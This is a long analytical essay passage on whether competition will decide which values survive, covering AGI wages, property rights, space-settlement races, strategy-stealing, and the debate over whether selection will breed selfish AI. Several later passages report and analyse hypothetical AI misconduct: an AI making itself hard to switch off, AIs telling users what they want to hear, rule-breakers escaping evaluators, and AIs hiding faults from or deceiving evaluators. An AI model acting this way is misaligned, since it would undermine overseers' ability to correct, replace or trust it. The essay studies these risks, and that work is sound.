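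We can roughly estimate the ceiling. Suppose a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2 an hour to use. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so matching it would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. But if 10¹⁴ operations a second are enough to do the brain's paid work, as Karnofsky assumed, the cost is 20 cents an hour. People would live comfortably at the top of this range but couldn't feed themselves at the bottom. The price of computing has also been falling for decades, and further falls would lower the whole range.

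Restrepo is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, people's total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI, though some individuals could still lose a great deal. People could always set up a zone without AI and go on producing as before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would in it. But he points out that this proof fails if production needs anything else that is scarce, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land.

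Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run for this reason. Suppose labour, capital and land have exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a production function like Korinek's. If labour and capital both grow tenfold and land stays fixed, wages fall by about a fifth. If they grow a millionfold, wages fall by three-quarters. Technological progress could more than offset this, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years, until progress slows. His own guess, which he does not derive from the model, is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

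Smith agrees that the outcome depends on which resource runs short. Comparative advantage protects people if AI is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. He thinks chips could plausibly be the limit because chip factories keep getting more expensive. If the limit is energy or land, he accepts that AI owners could bid up the price until people can't afford food, and he favours restricting how much energy and land data centres may use.

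Horses had a comparative advantage too, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960, because the land and labour that had supported them had better uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. But horses owned no property, and a horse with secure title to its pasture could have kept living off it even after tractors replaced its labour.

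### Living on property

Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he doesn't expect people to starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. The economist Bryan Caplan reports at Econlib that he and Hanson agree on a similar outcome, in which wages fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans consume far more than that because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *Life after work*, arguing that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off. They run a company that is trying to automate work, so they have an interest in this being true, but their argument is reasonable.

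In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future in which most people are idle and scrape by on small savings or state support. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, replied in *Superintelligence 18* that people should do quite well if they have some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and don't multiply too much. She thought the risks of failing to meet these conditions were not very large.

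Many people already have too little capital. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth. Some own a house or a field, but few could live on what it would earn. They would depend on redistribution by governments, which might need them less and less once most tax revenue came from machines.

What people own also matters. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated production becomes extremely cheap while some resources stay scarce. It finds that even a fixed stock of computing hardware earns high returns only as long as there is enough demand to use all of its capacity. Land near a power supply may be a safer investment than chips.

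Suppose people and AI-run funds each start with half of all wealth, which earns 10 per cent a year. The funds reinvest everything, and people spend 3 per cent of their wealth annually. After a century, people are nearly 900 times richer but own only 6 per cent of the total. If they mostly want software and manufactured goods, they are far better off. But if the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, their fortune buys only about an eighth as much land as it did at the start. Someone who had kept a farm would still own all of it, if they could pay the tax on its new value.

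The best reason to expect property rights to hold is that AI owners, or AIs that own things, would need them too. Hanson has argued that agents who depend on contracts with one another would be reluctant to rob humans, because that would cast doubt on everyone's claims. Today's pensioners, who produce little and could easily be overpowered by younger people, are a mild example. Workers with savings have good reason not to set a precedent for taking them.

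This protection is weaker when the powerful can treat a group as a special case. In 1887, the United States began to break up tribal lands into private plots. By 1934, Native Americans' land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million, while white Americans' property rights remained secure. The government had declared much of the tribal land surplus and opened it to settlers, and many Native American owners had lost their plots through sales, fraud or unpaid taxes.

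In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) considers how machines could gain resources both within the market and outside it. Within it, they could earn more than people or save more patiently. Outside it, they could use superior intelligence to extract money from people, or use force. Computer viruses already take computing power without paying for it. Among other policies, Korinek suggests reserving some property for humans and restricting how they can use it. A rule that people couldn't sell the land that feeds them would protect them from bad bargains, but not from anyone able to change the rule.

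Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* discussed a similar idea for uploads. A person and all their copies would count as one legal unit, with one vote and one share of a basic income, so that anyone who made too many copies would impoverish only their own family. One commenter objected that families who spent their share on comfort would have to defend it against families who spent theirs on competing and who might use force, hacking, persuasion or politics to take it. Another pointed out that almost any arrangement becomes possible once we assume an authority strong enough to enforce it.

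Perfectly enforced property rights would stop theft, but they wouldn't stop owners from selling, or from spending more than their rivals. Over many generations, most property would still pass to whoever was willing to consume the least and save the rest.

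## Whether competition decides which values last

Two owners may save everything they earn for different reasons. One likes owning things, and the other plans to spend her whole fortune on music in a thousand years. While both keep saving, their fortunes grow at the same rate, so competition favours neither. But the second owner falls behind if she pays for a few concerts in the meantime, and if she stops caring about music before the thousand years are up, she won't spend her fortune on it.

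The premise that winners pass on their values can fail in more than one way. Competition might replace agents who hold a value with agents who don't, or change what the surviving agents care about.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads who copy themselves freely. As neuroscience advances, engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload then has little reason to keep its own arithmetic module when a specialist firm rents out a better one. The same goes for language, and eventually for decisions about its own life, which it can leave to an executive module that has scanned its goals. Uploads who insist on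 doing these things themselves are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose out to those who outsource.

Each step makes sense to the upload that takes it, but the process may end with only unconscious modules trading with one another. We already live among complex structures, such as corporations, that presumably have no experiences and matter only because people do. Without the people, a society could be rich and technologically advanced and still be, in Bostrom's word, "uninhabited". He worries that nobody would be there to benefit, though he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such.

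The scenario depends on minds being divisible into interchangeable modules. But a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could be roughly as large and unified as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to expect it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't be copied or connected to one another. A colony of modules might also be conscious, since nobody knows which structures have consciousness.

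In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but competition rewards only drab, repetitive labour. People enjoy games, jokes, friendship and dancing because these tastes helped their ancestors to survive and have children. An upload doesn't need these tastes to survive or reproduce. If wages only just cover the cost of running an upload that works 24 hours a day, one that spends an hour a day dancing won't earn enough to keep running.

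Constant work might not be miserable. Assadi suggests that competition could give digital minds more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming. Either might make them work well, so we can't predict which from productivity alone.

Evolution has already produced consciousness, language and love, but Bostrom warns against taking this as reassurance that it tends towards such things. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, before anyone could wonder about its origins, observers on the remaining planets would all look back on a history of progress, just as we do.

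### Costly display

Evolution has also produced many traits and behaviours that look useless. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear, so peahens can use it to judge his health. Jokes, poems and lavish parties may similarly be hard-to-fake signals of wit or wealth. If uploads also needed to impress employers and allies, some of these activities might survive.

Bostrom can't rule this out, but he has three doubts. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. Uploads may also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank considering a loan looks at the applicant's accounts rather than his watch, and an auditor might similarly be able to inspect an upload's mind directly. An employer could also run a copy of the applicant for an afternoon. Finally, a display that uses a lot of resources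 needn't be worth having for its own sake. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their wealth, a display with little artistic value.

The second doubt seems the strongest, but it depends on having auditors whom everyone trusts and whom applicants can't learn to fool. Without such auditors, showing off might still be worthwhile.

Bostrom calls agents who remain conscious and keep their hobbies "eudaemonic", and distinguishes two ways they could lose to competitors. They might run out of resources and go extinct, or their numbers might hold up while their share of the world's wealth falls towards zero. He considers even the second a disaster, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Someone who cares only about how well existing people fare might find the second outcome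 quite tolerable.

### Hanson's race for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models how competition would affect settlers in space. "Seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, build colonies there and launch more seeds. He assumes that settlers differ in their values, or that their values can mutate, and that each colony chooses its own strategy. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. The process must also run long enough for small differences to affect the outcome.

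Suppose a colony has built up resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The colony then founds *G* = *R*/(*CA*) new ones. If each journey covers a distance *x*, and the time from one landing to the next is *T*, the settlers at the very front are those who solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G=\frac{R}{C\,A}\ge 1$$

Colonies at the front travel as fast as they can without dying out. If one seed in a million survives, a colony that waits until it has two million seeds will found two colonies on average. A colony that leaves with one million will found only one on average, but its descendants will reach the empty oases first. Competition therefore pushes *G*, the average number of seeds from each colony that survive, down to 1 at the front.

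In the model, colonies also gain a great deal from making their seeds tougher. If the danger is constant along the route and one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger per light year raises survival to one in a million. A colony would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

A colony that spent a tenth of its resources on concerts would have to launch later or send fewer seeds, and would fall behind the frontier. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences rush to catch up with the frontier instead of building anything lasting.

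The trunks still matter, though, because someone else could use them. Hanson notes that a slower wave of settlers with quite different preferences might follow the first and live on what it left. He considers his neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. The later settlers would never hold the frontier, but they might end up with much of the wealth. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, for example, would cover about half as much space, since 0.79³ is 0.49.

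The result also depends on settlers travelling in short hops. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's settlers pass through many generations, which gives selection time to act, whereas settlers who travel long distances at a time need only a few. Crossing a billion light years takes 100 million generations in hops of ten light years, but only ten generations in hops of 100 million light years. A type that gains 1 per cent on its rivals each generation would overwhelm them in the first case and be only about 10 per cent ahead in the second.

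Hanson's prediction is also conditional on a lack of coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. We can use selection to predict their behaviour only to the extent that they do not coordinate.

### Growing first and spending later

Hanson's concert-givers lose because they spend on concerts during the race, but they could wait. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and the same opportunities for growth, but one spends enough on music to lower its annual growth rate by 1 percentage point. Its resources then halve relative to the other group's about every 70 years, and after a thousand years it has about 1/22,000 as much. If the music lovers instead invest everything for the thousand years, the groups remain equal, and the music lovers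 can then spend half of all wealth on music, though they will have gone a thousand years without concerts.

Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, replied to Hanson's model in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that begin settling space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could launch the same kind of probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to start creating good lives once there was nowhere left to reach. The instruction might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

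In an endless universe, even that gap would eventually let the Locusts surround them. But space is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light years away are receding too fast to reach, so the race ends before the gap matters. Hanson has accepted that the plan could work for settlers who hold enough of the early frontier, though he thinks it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

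In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) states the idea more generally. Whatever strategy an AI with undesirable goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence, such as money or computing power, that its holder can later use for almost any purpose. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy.

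Christiano put this forward as an assumption, not a proven fact. He explained in the comments that he wanted other arguments to be able to rest on it, such as an argument that some method of controlling AI would turn out well if the assumption held.

If it does hold, competition eliminates impatience but not love of music. A music lover who is willing to wait competes as well as a Locust, and only those who want their concerts now lose out. The population's values still change, since many people care more about their own lives than about what happens in a thousand years, but much less is lost than Bostrom's scenarios suggest.

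The reply partly works even against the mindless outsourcers. A conscious upload could split itself into efficient modules while the competition lasted and leave instructions for reassembling it afterward. Few of us would be comfortable doing that, and it would work only if the modules still followed the instructions at the end.

### When waiting fails

Agents who postpone good lives in order to compete need a time when it becomes safe to stop waiting. The Eudaimonians' race ends when the reachable galaxies run out, but they still have to defend what they hold. If a galaxy needs only a tenth of its resources to fend off an equally large attacker, the rest can support good lives. If a slight advantage in weapons is enough for an attacker to win, nobody can safely stop arming. Bostrom observes that powers that expect to lose may cut back on worthwhile activities before anyone has overtaken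 them. While everyone waits, a universe of agents who love music but postpone it would look the same as one taken over by agents who enjoy nothing.

Values can also fade over time without being outcompeted. Suppose everyone initially cares about music, but in each generation one successor in a thousand stops caring and none starts. Even if both types grow equally fast, only 37 per cent of the population still cares after a thousand generations, and about one in 20,000 after ten thousand. Bostrom makes the general point that gains must at least equal such losses to keep a value from declining.

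Not everyone who wants a good future will save for it. Suppose each dollar set aside for future happiness is worth a tenth of a cent to each of a million people. Together they value it at $1,000, but the person who gives it up gets only a tenth of a cent's worth and may well prefer to keep the dollar. Bostrom argues that the eudaemonic type could disappear this way even if everyone wanted it to survive. He also worries about theft, and about unowned territory going to whoever gets there first.

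In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objects that people may not understand a capable AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. People could ask their own AI to compete for them, but if it defers to their mistakes, it may do worse than a rival that doesn't have to. Christiano replies that he imagines people asking their AI to gain flexible influence and keep them in control of it, rather than giving it an instruction like "start a car company." An AI that could do this would solve much of the problem, but someone first has to build one that is both very capable and loyal. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to AI systems with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

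Christiano and Dai also disagree about people who care little about the distant future. Christiano expects their indifference to give AI systems that do care about it a one-time advantage. Dai replies that a one-time loss could still eliminate much of the future's potential value. Both points seem right. If people squander nine-tenths of what they have at the start and then compete as well as anyone, they keep a tenth of what they might have had. That is a heavy loss, but it doesn't grow, whereas falling behind by 1 per cent a year would leave them with a tenth after about 230 years and still less after that.

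Some values can't be set aside now and acted on later. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage in competition. Refusing to threaten or harm others is a plausible candidate, because someone who thinks threats are wrong can't make them for a thousand years and then make up for it by stopping.

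Caring about how things turn out for everyone can be a weakness. Suppose two powers, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, are close to a war that has a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything and otherwise gives each an equal chance of winning. The Eudaimonians value their own victory at 100 and a Locust victory at 70, because these Locusts would leave some people alive. The Locusts value their own victory at 100 and anything else at 0. For the Eudaimonians, fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 51, so they would rather give in and get 70. For the Locusts, fighting is worth 30 and giving in is worth 0. The Eudaimonians should therefore back down if the Locusts threaten war, but the same threat wouldn't work on the Locusts.

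Competition can be wasteful even when it ends in a tie. In Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests, each contestant's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending on winning it. Two equal contestants each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they use up half of it. Ten equal contestants use up 90 per cent. Each contestant gets the same share as it would have without the contest, but of a much smaller total.

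In space, the waste might be smaller, because extra speed saves less and less time. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves nine million years on a journey of a billion light years. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes more than three times as much energy again and saves less than one million years. It is hard to say whether settlers would stop there, because in a race for unowned galaxies, arriving even slightly earlier could gain them a whole galaxy.

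### Copying without errors

Hanson's model assumes that settlers differ or mutate, and the Bostrom scenarios discussed so far assume that joyless agents will appear. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputes that they must. He quotes Perry Metzger, who thought that limited resources and competing actors able to pass on their characteristics were enough to guarantee selection pressure. Yudkowsky asks how much pressure these conditions would produce. If every copy is the same, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, however fierce the competition.

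Yudkowsky's example is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Its makers could encrypt its building instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles the whole text. A copying error would then always break the new machine rather than make it work a little differently. Some faults might still spread without changing the instructions. For instance, a robot arm missing one atom might build other arms missing the same atom. He supposes that such a fault cuts the time to make a copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

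This advantage is too small to matter. The faulty line would take about 100 million doublings to become twice as numerous relative to the others. But a population starting from a single machine would use up every atom in the observable universe in fewer than 270 doublings, and by then the faulty line would have gained less than two parts in a million. Once the material has run out, evolution can continue only if machines keep dying and making room for new ones, and tough machines might hardly ever die.

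Yudkowsky concludes that for evolution to build complex new traits, differences within a population have to be substantial, affect reproduction consistently and pass faithfully down many generations, and much of the population must keep being replaced. Companies don't meet these conditions because their offshoots don't resemble them closely enough. People design most of a company's complex features, and bankruptcy only weeds out some of the results. Digital minds could meet more of the conditions than either companies or tiny machines, because they can pass on their traits exactly and their owners may delete and restart them all the time. But they would lack new variation if their makers copied them perfectly.

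A commenter on the post replied that selection can matter a great deal without building anything complex. A copying machine with a broken off switch could overrun everything in one step. Hanson's fast settlers might similarly be very rare at the start and still end up at the front. In the 1 per cent example, if one agent in a billion cares only about growth and everyone else spends 1 per cent a year on other things, that agent's descendants will have as much as all the others combined after about 2,070 years, without any mutation.

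Bostrom accepts that advanced copying could make errors negligible, but he doesn't expect this to save the eudaemonic agents, because some people alive today would surely make many copies of themselves if they could, and would give up their leisure to make more. He sees no practical and ethical way to keep such people out of the starting population.

Perfect copying also doesn't prevent changes in values that come from learning or redesign. An upload that adds a new ability, or swaps one module for another, may end up with goals that neither part had. Preventing all of this might mean banning experiments and self-improvement, and Bostrom doesn't want to live in a world like that. He suggests looking into "safety pacts", in which an upload has a copy of itself oversee an upgrade, with authority to reverse it. This seems sensible for one upgrade, but over a thousand upgrades the overseers would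 have to keep comparing the upload with the original, since each change could look harmless when compared only with the previous version.

### Picking values and changing them

Whether selection changes values or only favors some existing ones therefore depends mostly on where new variation comes from. Suppose a population of uploads want between four and eight hours of leisure a day, and taking less leisure means growing faster. If they copy themselves exactly and never edit themselves, the four-hour type eventually makes up nearly the whole population. Selection can't produce an upload that wants three hours, because there was none at the start. If the eight-hour uploads can put off their leisure until the competition is over, each type may keep roughly its original share.

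The result is different if designers keep editing. Suppose that in each round they try a few small changes to the uploads' motivation and keep whichever raises output the most, and that this typically reduces the desire for leisure by 2 per cent. After a hundred rounds, uploads who began by wanting eight hours of leisure want about one, far less than anyone in the original population wanted. Competition has then changed values rather than selected among existing ones. Assadi compares this to the way whales lost their feet, and expects that goals that don't help in competition could disappear too.

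Waiting doesn't protect against this kind of change, because the edits alter the desire that the waiting was meant to satisfy. An upload could follow a thousand-year savings plan perfectly and, at the end, no longer want to stop saving. Designers could guard against this by testing how every edit affects goals as well as output, but they would then work more slowly than designers who tested only output.

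## Natural selection or breeding: who decides which AI systems are copied

Designers who edit digital minds to raise output are breeding them, much as farmers breed livestock. The argument's fourth premise is that no one else controls the winners' reproduction. This is false of AI systems today, because developers decide which models to train, release and run. Hendrycks argues that this control will protect people less than they might expect, because competition will lead developers to copy systems that act against human interests.

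### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, which would be dangerous once they are more capable than people.

The first claim relies on Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal spread. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. Successors resemble their predecessors because developers reuse what worked. Some systems spread faster because more customers choose them or more rivals imitate them.

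The second claim uses "selfish" as a technical term for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. An AI that takes over someone's job without knowing what a person is would be selfish too. This definition is broad enough to include the power loom, which makes the claim easier to establish but less alarming.

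Some of Hendrycks's more worrying examples involve traits that can spread without anyone wanting a selfish AI. Suppose a company uses two equally good AI assistants. It can switch one off in a second, but the other is so tied into payroll and email that removing it would stop work for a week. The company will probably keep the second one longer. An AI instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding AI has, and some extra ones. A model that learns from people's approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

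Biologists know several ways in which helping others can evolve, and Hendrycks argues that none of them would protect humans. One is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

where *c* is what the helper gives up, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an *r* of a half, so it pays to give up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. Between humans and AI systems, *r* is about zero, and no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion is the same.) Copies of one model have an *r* close to 1, so kin selection would favour AI systems that help each other.

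Reciprocity has a similar problem. If *w* is the chance that two agents meet again, helping is worthwhile when *wb* > *c*, where *b* is now the value of the returned favour. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of meeting a person again should give up at most 9 units to help if the person can return 10, but at most 0.09 if the person can return only 0.1. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them. Groups of cooperators can also outcompete other groups, but once people contributed nothing, a group that included them would lose to one made up only of AI systems.

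Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent AI systems would work out that harming people is wrong. This would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI systems act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that people use too much space and energy for the happiness they produce.

These arguments are mostly convincing about what would happen if people had no say in which AI systems are copied. But dogs aren't our kin either, and many are helpful because people bred them to be.

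### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks shows there will be natural selection in a minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. The conditions require some variants to leave more successors than others, but the cause could be a harsh winter or a breeder's choices.

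To separate the two, they use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in a 2009 book treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure features that affect how well natural selection works. Populations that score highly on all of them are paradigm cases, which can evolve complex new adaptations, and the rest are more or less marginal. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews with Godfrey-Smith's replies, discuss the main dimensions. AI development comes out roughly as follows:

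| Dimension | A population scores highly when | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity (*H*) | successors closely resemble their predecessors | very high between copies, lower between one model and the next |
| Variation (*V*) | its members differ a lot | near zero among copies of one model, moderate among models |
| Competition (*α*) | one member's reproduction reduces another's | high when models need the same chips and customers |
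| Continuity (*C*) | small changes in design cause small changes in fitness | mixed, with both small adjustments and large redesigns |
| Intrinsic causes (*S*) | success depends on a member's own features | mixed, since a weak model can spread if its owner has many customers |
| Specialisation (*G*) | only some members can reproduce | high, since developers copy a stored file and instances usually leave no successors |

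A low score on any of the first five can weaken selection. If heredity is too low, a population loses improvements faster than it accumulates them. If success depends on luck, as when lightning kills one of two identical twins, the population drifts. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Burian's review of the same book, explains that Godfrey-Smith therefore treats drift and selection as different regions of one space instead of opposing forces.

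A population can also move within the space. The cells in a human body descend from single-celled ancestors that competed freely, but a skin cell now leaves no descendants outside the body, however fast it divides. Dennett singles out Godfrey-Smith's term for this, "de-Darwinizing". Cancer cells are an exception, because they escape the usual limits and start competing again. Similarly to a skin cell, an instance of an AI model usually passes nothing on to the next model, however well it works for a customer.

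AI models also depend on people's machinery to copy them. Genes similarly need the rest of the cell to copy them, which is why Burian calls them "scaffolded" reproducers. This dependence doesn't by itself give anyone control over which models are copied. Viruses need their hosts' cells to reproduce, and natural selection still works on them extremely well.

Boudry and Friederich think another dimension, how far intelligent agents direct the process, matters most for AI. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before making it, and they choose which results to keep. Choosing the results matters more, because a breeder could select for obedience even if the changes were random.

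Knowing who selects AI systems, and for what, seems more useful for predicting whether they will be selfish than calling all of this natural selection, although we could call it that. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes a similar point about cultural change, which we can always describe as Darwinian by choosing a suitable definition, so what matters is whether the description is useful.

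### Dogs, hens and broilers

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because they choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often selected for low aggression, and a dog that bites people may be killed or kept from breeding. Developers similarly retrain chatbots that insult or endanger their users. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed AI weapons as some breeders have bred fighting dogs.

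Breeding also has limits. Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine*, a later summary of the paper, that thousands of years of domestication haven't removed self-preservation from cattle and pigs, which still struggle when people try to kill them. Boudry would like AI systems to have no such instinct. Developers have the advantage that their models have no wild ancestors to inherit it from, but the models do learn from human writing, much of which is about people trying to stay alive.

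Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, are a difficult case for the view that fast reproduction and improvement lead to dominance. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a comparison of three strains raised on the same feed: one without commercial selection since 1957, one without it since 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days old, the birds weighed an average of 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms respectively. Weight at that age had grown by about 3 per cent a year for nearly half a century, and the feed needed per kilogram of growth had roughly halved.

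Chickens are also numerous and breed quickly. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, about three for every person, and a hen kept to breed meat chickens can have well over a hundred chicks a year. Yet chickens have no influence over their future. Farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at around six weeks, months before they could breed, and the next generation comes from separate flocks that breeding companies control. If demand for chicken fell by half, farmers would raise half as many.

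Much of the chickens' improvement isn't good for them. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined about 51,000 British broilers in 2008 and found that more than a quarter walked poorly at around 40 days old, partly because they had grown so fast. Farmers also have to ration the feed of the parent birds, which would otherwise grow too heavy to stay healthy and breed well. A trait can spread because a breeder wants it, even if it would quickly disappear in the wild.

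But breeders can produce selfishness by accident. A hen that shares a cage may lay more eggs if she bullies her cagemates away from the food, so breeding from the best individual layers can spread aggression. In an experiment published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir instead selected families of hens by how well they did as a group in shared cages. The yearly death rate in those cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about 9 per cent in the fourth, and egg production rose sharply.

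Muir's result partly supports each side. Controlling reproduction doesn't guarantee docile animals, though Boudry and Friederich's examples may suggest that it does. But Muir needed only a few generations to reduce the problem, because he could measure it and change which animals he bred. Similarly, an AI developer who scores each agent on its own output might favour agents that leave their mistakes for colleagues to fix. The developer could instead score whole teams of people and agents.

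### When the breeders compete

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because breeders may have little choice. If a company must select the most competitive AI or lose its customers, competition determines which AI it selects. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection. Hendrycks sees the results in the shift from hand-written programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks, whose abilities often surprise their makers.

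Boudry and Friederich reply that products can become safer under fierce competition. Flying became much safer because passengers care about crashes and governments regulate airlines. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources per unit of energy produced, although Boudry attributes much of this to public fear of radiation.

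Air passengers have a strong reason to choose safe airlines because a crash could kill them. Buyers care less about harm to other people. Cars have become much safer for their occupants, but the number of pedestrians killed in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022, and larger vehicles are one suspected cause. Similarly, an AI that lies to its own user would probably lose customers faster than one that lies to other people on its user's behalf.

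Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee all the ways it could fail, and engineers understand neural networks much less well than they understand aircraft. They don't think either makes selection blind. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what genes were, and sometimes made mistakes. The Lenape potato, released in America in 1967 for making crisps, turned out to contain too much of the potato's natural toxins, and its breeders withdrew it a few years later. They could do this without understanding the genetics, but only because they noticed the toxins and were able to stop growing the potato.

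In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use models. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and Cowen wants a model that could justify that figure. The model should allow for people copying and recommending AI systems that please them. Most people don't want a ruthless assistant, so at least at first, selection should favour pleasant ones.

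We can put this in a very small model. Suppose that a rule-breaking version of an AI spreads *a* times as fast as an obedient one as long as nobody catches it, and that evaluators catch and delete a share *d* of the rule-breakers in each round. The rule-breakers gain ground only if

$$a\,(1-d) > 1$$

If customers dislike rule-breaking, *a* is less than 1 and the problem doesn't arise. If breaking rules brings a 20 per cent advantage, *a* is 1.2, and evaluators have to catch about 17 per cent of the rule-breakers each round to keep their share from growing. If they catch 30 per cent, the ratio of rule-breakers to obedient versions halves about every four rounds. If they catch only 10 per cent, rule-breakers that start as one in a thousand make up half the population after about 90 rounds. The outcome also depends heavily on what evaluators reward in Harris's more general model, where deceiving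 them can raise fitness.

Cowen also wants the model to include contracts. In economics, a "principal" who hires an "agent" can, under some conditions, get the best possible work out of it without watching it. One way is to charge the agent a fixed fee and let it keep everything it earns above that. Suppose an AI can earn $100 a day if it works hard and $60 if it shirks, and its owner charges it $90 a day. It keeps $10 if it works hard and loses $30 if it shirks. An AI that doesn't mind risk would accept the uncertain income and have a full incentive to work hard. One that dislikes risk would want a safer contract and would shirk somewhat. If it shirked altogether, people might stop investing in it.

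The contract works only if the AI can afford a loss and wants money or something money can buy, but Boudry hopes developers will avoid building AI systems with life goals of their own. The contract would also leave successful AI systems with growing savings, which they might eventually spend on copies of themselves that no breeder had chosen.

### What chickens can't do

Unlike chickens, AI systems can talk to the people who decide whether to keep them, and might change their minds. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users missed it that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Nothing suggests that the model planned this. Users had become attached to the way it wrote to them, which is one of the ways Hendrycks predicted AI systems would survive. OpenAI still made the final decision, and withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

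An AI might also deliberately hide its faults from evaluators. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this if it understood its situation well enough. But they point out that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

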